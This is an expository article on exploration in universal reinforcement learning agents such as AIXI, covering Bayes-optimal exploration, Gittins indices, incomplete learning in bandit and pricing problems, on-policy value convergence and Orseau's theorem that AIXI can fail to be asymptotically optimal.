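# Exploration in universal agents: dogmatic priors, asymptotic optimality and irreversible mistakes

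## What does it mean for an agent to explore an unknown environment?

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent can learn to act by trial and error, guided only by a numerical reward. The agent starts without knowing how its environment responds to its actions. It explores when it chooses an action in order to learn from the result, and exploits when it takes the action that looks best given what it already knows. Any agent that has to learn must choose between the two. Exploring gives up reward now and may do lasting damage, while exploiting may leave a much better option undiscovered.

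Theorists call an agent universal if its design covers every environment that a computer could simulate. Such agents need unlimited computing power, so nobody can build one, but they are still worth studying because unlimited computation doesn't remove the need to explore. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, points out that chess and Go become trivial with enough computing power, because an agent can search the whole game tree, whereas an agent in an unknown environment still has to decide how much to experiment.

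### The interaction loop

At each time step $t$, the agent chooses an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. For a robot, the actions might be motor commands and the observations camera images, and the reward might come from a human supervisor. By convention, the sets of actions and percepts are finite, and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

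The history $h_{<t}$ is the full record $a_1e_1a_2e_2\dots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$ of everything before step $t$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that takes a history and gives a probability for each possible next action. An environment $\nu$ is a rule that takes a history and the latest action and gives a probability for each possible next percept. The symbol $\mu$ stands for the true environment, the one the agent is actually in. A policy and an environment together fix the probability of every history, by multiplication:

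$$\nu^\pi(h_{<t})=\prod_{k=1}^{t-1}\pi(a_k\mid h_{<k})\;\nu(e_k\mid h_{<k}a_k)$$

This set-up assumes very little, and three missing assumptions matter for exploration.

The first is the Markov property, which means that the last observation and the current action are enough to predict what comes next. Most of the reinforcement learning literature deals with Markov decision processes, which have this property. In a general environment, what comes next can depend on the whole history. In Leike's example, you have to remember at the supermarket what is missing at home, because the shelves in front of you don't show it.

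Standard algorithms for Markov decision processes typically rely on visiting every state many times and averaging over the visits. This is impossible if the relevant state is the entire history, because the history grows at every step and the agent never encounters the same state twice. The agent can then learn only through hypotheses that connect one situation with another.

Finally, the agent may be unable to return to a state it has left. In an ergodic process, the agent reaches every state from every other in finite expected time, whatever its policy. A weaker condition is that, for any two states, some policy takes the agent from the first to the second in finite expected time. General environments need not satisfy either condition. An agent that loses an Atari game gets a new game, but a robot that drives off a cliff cannot learn from the mistake. A trap is a situation with low future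 reward from which no policy can recover.

(One assumption does remain. The agent sits outside the environment and touches it only through actions and percepts. That is accurate for a chess program and false for a real robot, whose computer is part of the world it acts on.)

### Counting future reward

The agent wants reward over the long run, but an infinite sum of rewards may diverge. The usual remedy is a discount function, a sequence of non-negative weights $\gamma_t$ with a finite sum. The weight that remains from step $t$ onwards is the normaliser

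$$\Gamma_t=\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k .$$

The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$, after a given history, is the expected discounted future reward divided by this normaliser:

$$V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})=\frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^\pi_\nu\!\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k\;\middle|\;h_{<t}\right]$$

Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps values between 0 and 1 at every step. For example, a policy that always receives reward 1 has value 1 no matter when it is evaluated. The best attainable value in $\nu$ is $V^*_\nu$, and a policy that attains it after every history is optimal for $\nu$.

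The most common choice is geometric discounting, $\gamma_t=\gamma^t$ with a fixed $\gamma$ below 1. Then $\Gamma_t=\gamma^t/(1-\gamma)$, so dividing by the normaliser amounts to multiplying by $1-\gamma$, which is the form Kim and Lee (2026) use in *A Model-Free Universal AI*.

How far ahead does such an agent effectively look? The effective horizon is the smallest number of steps after which at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the remaining weight is left:

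$$H_t(\varepsilon)=\min\{k:\Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t\le\varepsilon\}$$

With geometric discounting, the ratio $\Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t$ is $\gamma^k$. For $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the horizon is 44 steps, because $0.9^{43}\approx0.0108$ is still above $\varepsilon$ and $0.9^{44}\approx0.0097$ is below it. For $\gamma=0.99$ the horizon is 459 steps. These horizons are the same at every time step. With $\gamma_t=1/t^2$, however, the horizon grows with time and is roughly $99t$, so at step 1,000 the agent looks about 99,000 steps ahead.

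The effective horizon limits how much value an experiment can add. Two policies that act alike for the next $H_t(\varepsilon)$ steps differ in value by at most $\varepsilon$. For the agent with a 44-step horizon, a discovery that does not change its actions until after the 44th step can therefore add at most 0.01 to the value.

### Beliefs about the environment

The agent doesn't know $\mu$, but it has a countable class of candidate environments, and the theory assumes that $\mu$ is one of them. For universal agents, the class contains all computable environments, meaning those where a program can calculate the probability of the next percept from the history and the action. The class is countable because programs are finite strings of symbols. Leike regards the assumption that $\mu$ is computable as weak, since current theories of physics are computable and nothing suggests that the physical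 universe isn't.

The prior $w$ gives each environment in the class a positive weight, and the weights sum to 1. Positivity matters because no evidence can revive a hypothesis that starts at zero, as Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, a thesis that implements many of these agents in software, points out. The average of all the environments under these weights is the Bayesian mixture,

$$\xi=\sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu ,$$

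which is itself an environment: it takes a history and an action and gives probabilities for the next percept, namely the agent's own predictions. After a history $h$ the prior turns into the posterior. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, write it as

$$w(\nu\mid h)=w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(h)}{\xi(h)} .$$

An environment gains weight when it assigned the percepts a higher probability than the mixture did. The agent's action choices don't count as evidence, because the policy's action probabilities appear in both the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule and cancel.

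Suppose the agent's class contains two environments, A and B, each with two levers. The left lever always gives a reward of 0.5. The right lever gives a reward of 1 or 0, and the probability of 1 is 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B. The prior assigns a weight of 0.3 to A and 0.7 to B. Under the mixture, the right lever gives 1 with probability $0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.2=0.38$. If the agent pulls it and receives 1, the weight of A rises to $0.3\times0.8/0.38\approx0.63$.

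| Action and reward | Probability in A | Probability in B | Probability in the mixture | New weight of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Right, 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.63 |
| Right, 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.62 | 0.10 |

A single pull of the right lever cannot show for certain whether the agent is in A or B, because both results are possible in both environments. (In a class of deterministic environments, a single wrong prediction rules out a candidate permanently.) Pulling the left lever never changes the weights, because the lever behaves the same way in A and B.

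### Acting on those beliefs

A Bayes-optimal policy maximises value in the mixture $\xi$, so it is the best policy by the agent's own beliefs. Because $\xi$ contains a prediction for every possible history, the policy specifies in advance what to do after each result the agent might see.

AIXI is the Bayes-optimal agent for the class of all computable environments (slightly enlarged for technical reasons), with a prior that favours simple ones. An environment $\nu$ gets weight in proportion to $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$, its Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. An environment that needs ten bits more than another therefore starts with about a thousandth of its weight. Program length depends on the programming language, or formally on the universal Turing machine, so there is a different AIXI for each choice. No algorithm can compute $K$,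 and AIXI is also incomputable. It serves as an ideal to prove things about, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) reports that it is considered a "theoretical gold standard" for single agents because its hypotheses are so general.

This definition doesn't mention exploration. Many practical systems add it by giving the agent a bonus for novel or surprising observations. A well-known problem with these bonuses is that an agent rewarded for unpredictable percepts may stay in front of a television showing random noise. A Bayes-optimal agent explores without such a bonus.

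To calculate the optimal value in $\xi$, one alternates between choosing the best action and averaging over the percepts that might follow. Each later action is chosen after the earlier percepts, so it can depend on what the agent has learned from them. *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2012) describes this as planning over pairs of a physical state and a belief state. An action can therefore have a higher value just because it leads to a more useful belief state.

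The levers show the sums involved. Let $\gamma=0.9$. Pulling left forever has value 0.5. Pulling right looks worse, with an expected reward of only 0.38, and an agent that compared the next rewards alone would never touch it. But consider this plan: pull right once, stay with the right lever if it pays 1, and otherwise go back to the left lever for good. After a success the right lever's expected reward is about 0.58. After a failure the left lever still pays 0.5. From the second step on, the plan therefore earns $0.38\times0.58+0.62\times0.5\approx0.53$ per step on average. The test costs 0.12 in expected reward, once, at a weight of 0.1. It gains 0.03 at every later step, and those steps carry a combined weight of 0.9. The value of the plan is

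$$0.1\times0.38+0.9\times0.53=0.515 ,$$

which beats 0.5. A longer plan with more tests might do better still, so this is a lower bound. Either way the Bayes-optimal agent pulls the right lever, and it does so purely for expected reward.

The same calculation explains why the agent doesn't keep watching the noisy television. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) defines the value of information as how much the agent's history raises its best achievable expected return, compared with acting from the same state on its initial beliefs. Hours of television noise add no value by this measure, despite providing plenty of data. Ruling out an empty stretch of a maze adds value because it narrows the remaining search. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) likewise says that AIXI treats exploratory actions as rewarding only where it expects the knowledge to be useful,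 and that it stops exploring once it is certain enough.

Bayes-optimal action can therefore include exploration as well as exploitation. The agent explores when its prior and discount function imply that the expected benefit outweighs the reward it gives up. Lidayan and colleagues give the example of a caterpillar that hatches on a weed, where it can eat for a sure reward. There is a one-in-ten chance that a nearby bush is a better source of food, but getting there takes energy. If the caterpillar gives enough weight to future rewards, it goes to look and comes back if it finds nothing, but if it discounts them steeply, the Bayes-optimal choice is to stay on the weed.

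With the levers, a discount of $\gamma=0.5$ is steep enough to stop the Bayes-optimal agent from exploring. The test still lowers expected immediate reward by 0.12, which is a loss of 0.06 after weighting by 0.5. Even if one pull revealed the true environment, expected later reward would rise only from 0.5 to $0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.5=0.59$ per step, which is a gain of 0.045 after weighting by 0.5. The agent therefore pulls left. Pulling left doesn't change its beliefs, so it makes the same choice at every later step. If the true environment is A, it earns 0.5 per step forever, although the other lever yields 0.8 on average.

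This agent acts correctly given its beliefs, and it perfectly predicts the results of the lever it pulls. Such a case is easy to construct with two levers and a steep discount, but AIXI's prior includes every computable environment, and its horizon may be far longer. Would AIXI learn to act well if it explored only when it expected exploration to be worthwhile?

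## Why would a rational agent stop experimenting while it may still be wrong?

Statisticians and economists studied this problem long before anyone raised it about AIXI. Their usual setting is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. Each arm pays random rewards at a fixed but possibly unknown rate, and the agent learns about an arm only by pulling it. The two levers above are the smallest interesting case. The left one is known to pay 0.5, and the right one may be better (environment A) or worse (environment B).

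### Giving up on an unknown arm

With a discount of 0.9, a plan with a single test of the right lever had a value of 0.515, but the best plan has a higher value. Each success multiplies the odds on A by four and each failure divides them by four, so the agent's belief depends only on the number of successes minus the number of failures. The Bayes-optimal policy is to pull right until failures outnumber successes by one, and then to pull left forever.

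To check this, let $\varphi$ be the expected value of $\gamma^\tau$, where $\tau$ is the number of pulls before the agent quits. A failure on the first pull ends the trial. A success leaves the agent two net failures away from quitting, which contributes $\varphi^2$. In environment A, therefore,

$$\varphi=0.9\,(0.2+0.8\,\varphi^2),$$

which gives $\varphi\approx0.213$. With the two probabilities swapped, B gives $\varphi\approx0.850$. The right lever pays 0.3 more per pull than the left one in A and 0.3 less in B, so the trial gains

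$$0.3\times0.3\times(1-0.213)-0.7\times0.3\times(1-0.850)\approx0.039$$

over pulling left, for a total value of 0.539. After one net failure the weight of A is down to 0.097. The same calculation with weights of 0.097 and 0.903 comes to about −0.018, and a longer trial would lose more. The agent quits, and because pulling left teaches it nothing, it never comes back.

If the true environment is A, the probability $q$ that the agent ever quits satisfies $q=0.2+0.8q^2$. The relevant solution is $q=1/4$, and an agent that quits permanently abandons a lever worth 0.8 for one worth 0.5.

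The general tool for such problems is the Gittins index, after the statistician John Gittins. The index of an arm is the sure payment per step that would leave the agent indifferent between taking the payment forever and playing the arm with the freedom to switch to the payment later. *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026) gives an equivalent definition, the largest discounted average reward that the agent can get from the arm by choosing well when to stop:

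$$G=\sup_{\tau\ge1}\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t r_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1}\gamma^t\right]}$$

The right lever's index starts at about 0.62, although its expected next reward is only 0.38. The index is higher because the agent is free to quit, so it can stay for a long run of successes and cut short a run of failures. After one net failure, the index falls to about 0.42, below the 0.5 that the left lever offers. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, summarize the method as comparing each uncertain option with an equivalent certain one.

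With many unknown arms, the optimal policy is to pull the arm with the highest index, as Gittins and Jones proved in 1974. *Switching Costs and the Gittins Index* (Banks and Sundaram, 1994) states that this result holds when the arms are independent, the discounting is geometric and the horizon is infinite. Without the theorem, the agent would have to plan over its beliefs about all the arms at once.

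The agent can also get stuck when no arm's reward distribution is known in advance. Banks and Sundaram (1992), in *Denumerable-Armed Bandits*, consider independent arms, each with a finite number of possible reward distributions. They prove that, at any time, the arm an optimal strategy selects has a positive probability of remaining an optimal choice forever. An agent that stays with that arm never finds out whether the others are better.

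*Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation* (Brezzi and Lai, 2000) treats the discounted problem more generally. Pulling an arm doesn't change its payoff distribution, and the agent's beliefs about an arm change only when it pulls that arm. The Gittins index gives the optimal policy for this problem, and an agent that follows it settles on an inferior arm with positive probability. An agent that instead cycled through all the arms forever would learn every payoff rate, but it would keep losing reward by pulling inferior arms.

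### Sellers who never find the right price

Economists came to the subject through pricing. In Rothschild's *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (1974), a seller doesn't know how likely customers are to buy at each of two prices. Each price is an arm, and each customer is one pull. The seller maximises expected discounted profit over an infinite horizon. Rothschild proved that with positive probability the seller settles on the less profitable price after a run of bad luck. Two shops with the same customers and the same initial beliefs can therefore end up charging different prices.

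With only two prices, every experiment is a big step, which might explain why the seller stops experimenting. A seller free to choose any price could experiment by a cent at a time. Andrew McLennan examined that case in 1984, using two possible straight-line demand curves that cross at one price. At that price customers are equally likely to buy under either curve, so a sale gives no information about which curve is true.

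Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, give a numerical example of such curves. At price $p$, a customer buys with probability $1.4-0.9p$ under the first curve and $0.8-0.3p$ under the second. The curves cross at $p=1$, where the seller earns an average of 0.5 per customer. If the first curve is true, the best price is about 0.78, at which the seller averages 0.544 per customer. If the second is true, the best price is about 1.33, and the average is 0.533.

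A myopic seller, who considers only the next customer, charges exactly 1 when their belief in the second curve is 2/3, and learns nothing from then on. If the belief starts at 1/3, it never gets past 2/3, because as it approaches 2/3 the price approaches 1, each sale becomes less informative, and the updates shrink. The belief can converge only to 0 or to 2/3. Bayesian beliefs don't change on average, so the seller assigns each limit probability 1/2. If the second curve is the true one, the belief can't converge to 0, so the price is certain to converge to 1, where sales are uninformative.

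McLennan's theorem also covers sellers who care about the future. For some demand curves, there is a range of positive discount factors at which the optimal policy still leaves the seller ignorant with positive probability. *Some People Never Learn, Rationally* (Loertscher and McLennan, 2020) extends the result to any finite number of hypotheses. Beliefs can be drawn towards the critical belief even without a barrier they cannot cross, because near it a step closer makes the next experiment less informative and a step away makes the next one more informative.

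Easley and Kiefer (1988) give the general account in *Controlling a Stochastic Process with Unknown Parameters*. An agent repeatedly chooses an action, and the distribution of outcomes depends on the action and on an unknown parameter. Under general conditions the agent's beliefs converge, but not necessarily to the true parameter. Convergence alone isn't evidence that the agent has learned the truth, because under Bayes' rule the expected future belief always equals the present belief, and a bounded quantity with that property must converge. In the limit, every hypothesis that keeps some weight predicts the same results for the action the agent takes, and that action is the best one for the next step given those beliefs. The lever example meets both conditions, since A and B make the same predictions about the left lever and left looks better than right.

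Whether complete learning is optimal depends on the problem. *A Structured Multiarmed Bandit Problem and the Greedy Policy* (Mersereau, Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis, 2008) studies arms whose expected payoffs all depend on one unknown number, with different known coefficients. If no coefficient is zero, every pull gives information about that number, so the agent learns it under any policy, and the optimal policy settles on the best arm with probability 1. If there is also an arm with a coefficient of zero that looks best under some beliefs, and the uncertainty is normally distributed, the agent can end up choosing that arm forever although another is better.

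Learning the truth need not reduce the agent's reward much either. Easley and Kiefer (1989), in *Optimal Learning with Endogenous Data*, prove that for any chosen margin, some policy comes within that margin of the optimal value and always learns every parameter that the data can identify. Intuitively, the agent can space its experiments so far apart that the total discounted reward it loses to them stays below the margin. Other policies within the same margin never learn the truth. Both kinds of policy have nearly the same value, so maximising value does not ensure that the agent eventually learns the truth.

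### An agent that runs three tests

The levers involve bad luck. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, give an example in which every environment is deterministic and the agent stops anyway. Time starts at 0. Action 0 always pays 1/2. Action 1 pays 0 before some unknown time $i$ and 1 from then on, or else it pays 0 forever. The agent gives "never" a prior weight of 1/2 and gives a switch at time $i$ the weight

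$$w(\nu_i)=\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)},$$

which adds up to the other 1/2. The discount is 0.9.

Suppose the agent tries action 1 once, at time 0. With probability 1/4 the switch is already on, and the agent earns 1 forever. Otherwise it earns nothing for one step and returns to action 0, for a value of $0.9\times0.5=0.45$. The plan's expected value is $0.25+0.75\times0.45=0.5875$, compared with 0.5 for never trying action 1, so a Bayes-optimal agent must explore at some point.

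Now suppose a test at time $k$ has failed. This rules out every switch time up to $k$. The later switch times had a combined prior weight of $1/(2(k+2))$, so the weight of "never" rises to

$$\frac{1/2}{1/2+1/(2(k+2))}=\frac{k+2}{k+3}.$$

Taking action 0 doesn't change this number, however long the agent waits. Consider any plan that begins with another test. If "never" is true, the test pays 0 and nothing afterwards can beat 0.5 per step, so the plan is worth at most 0.45. If it's false, the plan is worth at most 1. By the agent's beliefs, then, the value of the plan is at most

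$$0.45\cdot\frac{k+2}{k+3}+\frac{1}{k+3}=0.45+\frac{0.55}{k+3}.$$

For $k=100$ the bound is about 0.455. It falls below 0.5 once $k+3$ exceeds 11, that is, from $k=9$ on. At $k=8$ it equals 0.5, but no actual test attains it. The bound covers any continuation, including further tests, so no schedule of tests can exceed it. After one failed test at time 9 or later, the agent never experiments again.

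Cohen and colleagues compare particular plans and don't work out the optimal policy, but it's possible to do so by working backwards. After a failure at time $k$, a test at a later time $n$ succeeds with probability

$$\frac{n-k}{(n+2)(k+3)},$$

which grows with waiting but never reaches $1/(k+3)$. A test followed by a return to action 0 breaks even at a success probability of 1/11. Waiting makes success more likely, but discounting makes a later success worth less. The best compromise is to test at time 1, at time 7 if that fails, and at time 106 if that fails too. The last test barely pays, with a success probability of 0.0917. After a third failure the agent never takes action 1 again.

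If the switch comes at time 200, the agent misses it. From then on, action 1 would give a reward of 1 at every step, but the agent keeps collecting 1/2 forever. After the failure at time 106, it still assigns a weight of 1/109 to a later switch, and it will assign the same weight at time one million, because none of its actions after the failure provide evidence about whether the switch has happened.

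Each of these decisions is rational in the ordinary sense, since no other choice has a higher expected value under the agent's beliefs. Those beliefs are also coherent. Before the first pull, the agent with the levers can calculate that it will quit with probability 0.775, and that cases where A is true account for 0.075 of this. The ratio is 0.097, which is the weight it will give to A when it quits. Similarly, a switch after time 106 has a prior weight of only 1/216, and the agent accepts that small chance of a permanent loss because guarding against it would sacrifice more expected reward than it would gain. But in every environment where the switch comes after time 106, the agent never learns that it is wrong about its best action. Cohen and colleagues nevertheless consider it reasonable for an agent to stop exploring, since further exploration can be dangerous.

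### Patience

A more patient agent gives later rewards more weight, so it tests for longer. For the levers, the same calculation at other discounts gives:

| Discount | Weight of A below which the agent quits | Net failures before quitting | Probability of quitting if A is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.39 | 0 (never starts) | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.16 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 0.99 | 0.021 | 3 | 1/64 |
| 0.999 | 0.0022 | 4 | 1/256 |

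The probability of a permanent mistake shrinks quickly but is positive at every fixed discount below 1. In the switch example, one more test is certainly not worthwhile once $k+3$ exceeds $(2-\gamma)/(1-\gamma)$. That threshold is 11 at a discount of 0.9, 101 at 0.99 and 1,001 at 0.999, so a more patient agent tests for longer but still eventually stops.

Patience can have a larger effect on McLennan's seller. Loertscher and McLennan note that when the discount factor is close to 1, choosing an almost uninformative price is generally suboptimal. The optimal policy jumps from one side of the crossing price to the other, so the seller's beliefs no longer settle there.

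The outcome also changes if the agent becomes more patient as it ages. With the discount $\gamma_t=1/t^2$, the current step carries only about $1/t$ of the remaining weight, so a failed test at time $n$ loses about $0.5/n$ in value. Suppose the last test failed at a large time $k$ and the agent waits until $n=4k$. A new test then succeeds with probability about $3/n$, and success gains 0.5, so the expected gain of about $1.5/n$ exceeds the loss. The same argument applies after every failure. This agent tests less and less often but never stops, so it finds the switch no matter when it occurs.

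That rescue depends on a harmless test, one that loses only a single step's reward. AIXI's class also contains environments where trying an action once ruins all later reward, and a prior that favours them can block exploration from the start. Laurent Orseau proved that even without such a prior, AIXI does not become optimal in every computable environment.

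## What does a Bayesian agent learn, and what can it never learn?

The agents in the previous section that gave up too early still correctly predicted the results of the action they kept taking, so they knew what their own behaviour was worth. More generally, if a Bayesian agent's prior gives the true environment any positive weight, the agent's predictions about the consequences of its own policy converge to the truth. Orseau's result that AIXI can fail follows from this convergence.

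### Forecasting without acting

The first example is a forecaster that takes no actions. It guesses each symbol in a sequence before seeing it, always choosing the one to which its Bayesian mixture assigns the highest probability. In this example, the true hypothesis is in the forecaster's hypothesis class and determines the sequence completely.

Leike argues that such a forecaster makes only finitely many mistakes. When a guess is wrong, the mixture assigned probability at most 1/2 to the symbol that appeared, because the wrong symbol had at least as high a probability. The true hypothesis assigned that symbol probability 1, so by Bayes' rule its weight at least doubles with every mistake. No weight can exceed 1, so if the true hypothesis starts with weight $w$, the forecaster makes at most $\log_2(1/w)$ mistakes. Under a prior of $2^{-K}$, a sequence generated by a 20-bit program causes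 at most 20 mistakes, however long the sequence is.

If the sequence is random, even a forecaster that knows the true probabilities makes mistakes. Let $E$ be the number it expects to make. Marcus Hutter, who introduced AIXI in 2000, proved that the Bayesian forecaster's expected number exceeds $E$ by at most

$$2\ln(1/w)+2\sqrt{2E\ln(1/w)} .$$

For $w=2^{-20}$, this bound allows about 361 extra mistakes (36%) when the informed forecaster makes 1,000, and about 3,360 (3.4%) when it makes 100,000. The excess can be much smaller if the outcomes are less evenly balanced. For a binary sequence whose symbol probabilities always differ from 1/2 by at least 0.3, Leike proves a limit of $\ln(1/w)/0.3$, or about 46 extra mistakes in total.

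The guesses have no effect on the sequence, so every symbol tests every hypothesis. An agent, by contrast, influences what it sees.

### The consequences of the agent's own policy

When the agent follows a policy $\pi$ in the true environment $\mu$, it is in the same position as the forecaster with respect to the one sequence of actions and percepts that results.

One of the terms in the mixture $\xi$ is $w(\mu)\mu$, and no term is negative, so for every history $h$

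$$\xi^\pi(h)\ge w(\mu)\,\mu^\pi(h).$$

This property is called dominance, or a grain of truth in game theory. It extends from histories to all events, including those that concern the infinite future. If $\mu$ has a prior weight of 0.01, the agent assigns a probability of at least 0.005 to an event whose true probability is 0.5. The agent may badly underestimate an event's probability, but it never assigns probability zero to an event that has a positive probability under $\mu$.

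Next, the weight of the true environment has to stay away from zero. Bad luck can reduce it, as when the right lever pays 0 in environment A. The inverse of the weight shows how far this can go. After a history $h$ and an action $a$, the expected value of the next inverse weight, using the true probabilities, is

$$\sum_e \mu(e\mid ha)\,\frac{\xi(h)\,\xi(e\mid ha)}{w(\mu)\,\mu(h)\,\mu(e\mid ha)}=\frac{\xi(h)}{w(\mu)\,\mu(h)}\sum_e\xi(e\mid ha)=\frac{1}{w(\mu\mid h)} .$$

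The true probability of the percept cancels and the mixture's probabilities sum to 1, so the expected next value of the inverse weight equals its present value. (If the mixture allows percepts that $\mu$ rules out, they drop out of the sum and the expected value is lower.) This makes the inverse weight a martingale. A martingale that is never negative converges to a finite limit with probability 1, so the weight itself stays above zero.

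We can check this calculation with the lever example. If A is true and its weight starts at 0.3, the inverse weight is 3.33. One pull of the right lever changes the inverse weight to 1.58 with probability 0.8 and to 10.33 with probability 0.2, so its average is still 3.33. The average weight rises from 0.3 to about 0.52.

A non-negative martingale also has a probability of at most $1/c$ of ever reaching $c$ times its starting value, so the true environment's weight has at most a 1% chance of ever falling to a hundredth of its initial value.

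The last step is the merging-of-opinions theorem, which David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962. It applies to two probability distributions over the same infinite sequence, here the true distribution and the agent's beliefs. The theorem requires that every event with probability zero under the agent's beliefs also has probability zero under the true distribution, which dominance guarantees. Then, as the observations come in, the total variation distance between their predictions for the whole remaining future goes to zero, with probability 1 under the true distribution. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any single event.

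QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, proves the theorem with a likelihood ratio, the probability of the observations under one distribution divided by their probability under the other. For a Bayesian mixture, that ratio is just the posterior weight of $\mu$ divided by its prior weight. Write $w_n$ for the posterior weight after $n$ steps and $w_\infty$ for its limit. The lecture's formula for the distance then becomes

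$$d_n=\frac{\mathbb{E}_\xi\big[\,|w_\infty-w_n|\;\big|\;h\,\big]}{2\,w_n}.$$

The numerator is how much the agent expects the weight of $\mu$ to change from now on. It goes to zero because the weight converges and stays between 0 and 1. The denominator doesn't go to zero, because the weight of the true environment stays positive, so $d_n$ goes to zero. The formula also explains why an agent that has stopped pulling the right lever for good predicts so well. Under its policy the weights will never change again, so the numerator and the prediction error are both exactly zero.

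Merging is a demanding standard because it covers events about the entire future. QuantEcon simulates two observers of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. They start by assigning heads probabilities of 0.11 and 0.89. After 600 flips, their forecasts for the next flip are about 0.01 apart, but the total variation distance between their beliefs is still 0.23.

Neither observer's beliefs ever merge with the truth in this sense. Each started with a smooth prior over all possible biases, which gives zero weight to a bias of exactly 0.65. Both observers therefore assign probability 0 to the long-run frequency of heads being 0.65, however many flips they see, although its true probability is 1. A universal agent avoids this problem because its class is countable, so each candidate can have positive weight. Leike proves that even without strong merging, an agent with a bounded effective horizon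 learns the value of its policy as long as its predictions become accurate over any fixed number of steps.

The step from predictions to value is short. Two distributions at distance $d_n$ can't disagree by more than $d_n$ about the expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1, and a policy's value is such an expectation. Therefore

$$|V^\pi_\xi(h)-V^\pi_\mu(h)|\le d_n ,$$

and the agent's estimate of what its policy is worth converges to the true value with probability 1. This is on-policy value convergence. It requires no Markov property, no return to earlier states and no absence of traps. If the agent has fallen into a trap, it learns that its future reward will be low.

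### Actions the agent does not take

The agent's estimate $V^\pi_\xi$ approaches $V^\pi_\mu$, but the best attainable value $V^*_\mu$ may remain far above both. This argument involves no comparison between the policy $\pi$ and a better one.

The reason lies in how Bayes' rule moves the weights. For any two environments,

$$\frac{w(\nu\mid h)}{w(\mu\mid h)}=\frac{w(\nu)}{w(\mu)}\cdot\frac{\nu(h)}{\mu(h)} .$$

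If $\nu$ and $\mu$ give the same probability to every percept along the path the agent takes, the last fraction is always 1. The ratio of their weights then stays at its prior value, even if their predictions for every other action are opposite.

In a variation on the lever example, the agent learns about one lever but never about the other. It is now uncertain about both levers, each of which pays either 1 or 0. The left lever pays 1 with probability 0.6 or 0.4, and the right lever pays 1 with probability 0.9 or 0.1. The agent considers both values equally likely for the left lever, but assigns a probability of only 0.2 to the right lever's value being 0.9. The true values are 0.6 for the left lever and 0.9 for the right.

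Let the discount be 0.5. The Bayes-optimal agent then never touches the right lever. To see this, let $p$ be its current probability that the left lever pays, which always lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Staying with the left lever is worth $p$. A plan that begins with the right lever has an expected first reward of $0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.1=0.26$. Even if that one pull revealed everything about both levers, the plan would be worth at most

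$$0.5\times0.26+0.5\,(0.2\times0.9+0.8\,p)=0.22+0.4\,p ,$$

which is less than $p$ for every $p$ in that range. Suppose the first 50 pulls of the left lever bring 30 successes:

| Left lever pays with probability | Right lever pays with probability | Prior weight | Weight after 50 pulls | Weight in the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9 (the true environment) | 0.10 | 0.197 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.786 | 0.80 |
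| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.003 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.014 | 0 |

The agent now expects the left lever to pay with probability 0.597, very close to the true 0.6. Its estimate for the right lever is still 0.26, although the true probability is 0.9. The true environment's weight has doubled, but it can never get past 0.20, because the second environment predicts the left lever equally well and started with four times the weight. So merging doesn't mean that the agent identifies its environment.

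Game theory has an equilibrium concept with the same gap. In *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, Levine and Fudenberg (1993) study situations in which each player's strategy is the best response to that player's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct along the path of play. The players may be wrong about what would happen off that path, and repeating the game never corrects them. For example, a firm may stay out of a market because it expects the established seller to start a price war. If the seller would share the market peacefully, the firm is wrong, but it will never see evidence of this while it stays out. In a Nash equilibrium, the firm's strategy would have to be a best response to what the seller would really do. The agent with the two levers is in the firm's position, with the environment in place of the seller.

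### Orseau's theorem

The two-lever agent fails because it discounts steeply and has a pessimistic prior. Hutter hoped that a patient agent with a broad prior would do better. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011), he had conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning that the time average of the gap between the best attainable value and AIXI's value would go to zero.

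The conjecture was plausible because AIXI extends, and takes its prior from, Ray Solomonoff's method of induction, which learns to predict every computable sequence. However, *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors* (Orseau, 2010) proved that optimality in prediction doesn't carry over to an agent that acts. The proof covers infinite horizons and every static prior, meaning a prior that the agent fixes at the start and then updates only by Bayes' rule. Lattimore and Hutter call the result somewhat surprising, since people normally assume that Bayesian agents explore in a principled way.

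Leike's compact version of the theorem covers any class that includes all computable environments and any prior that gives each of them positive weight. For every such class and prior, there is an environment in the class and a time $t_0$ such that, with probability 1, the Bayes-optimal agent's value is exactly 1/2 below the best attainable value at every step from $t_0$ on. The average gap then approaches 1/2, so the agent also fails the weak standard.

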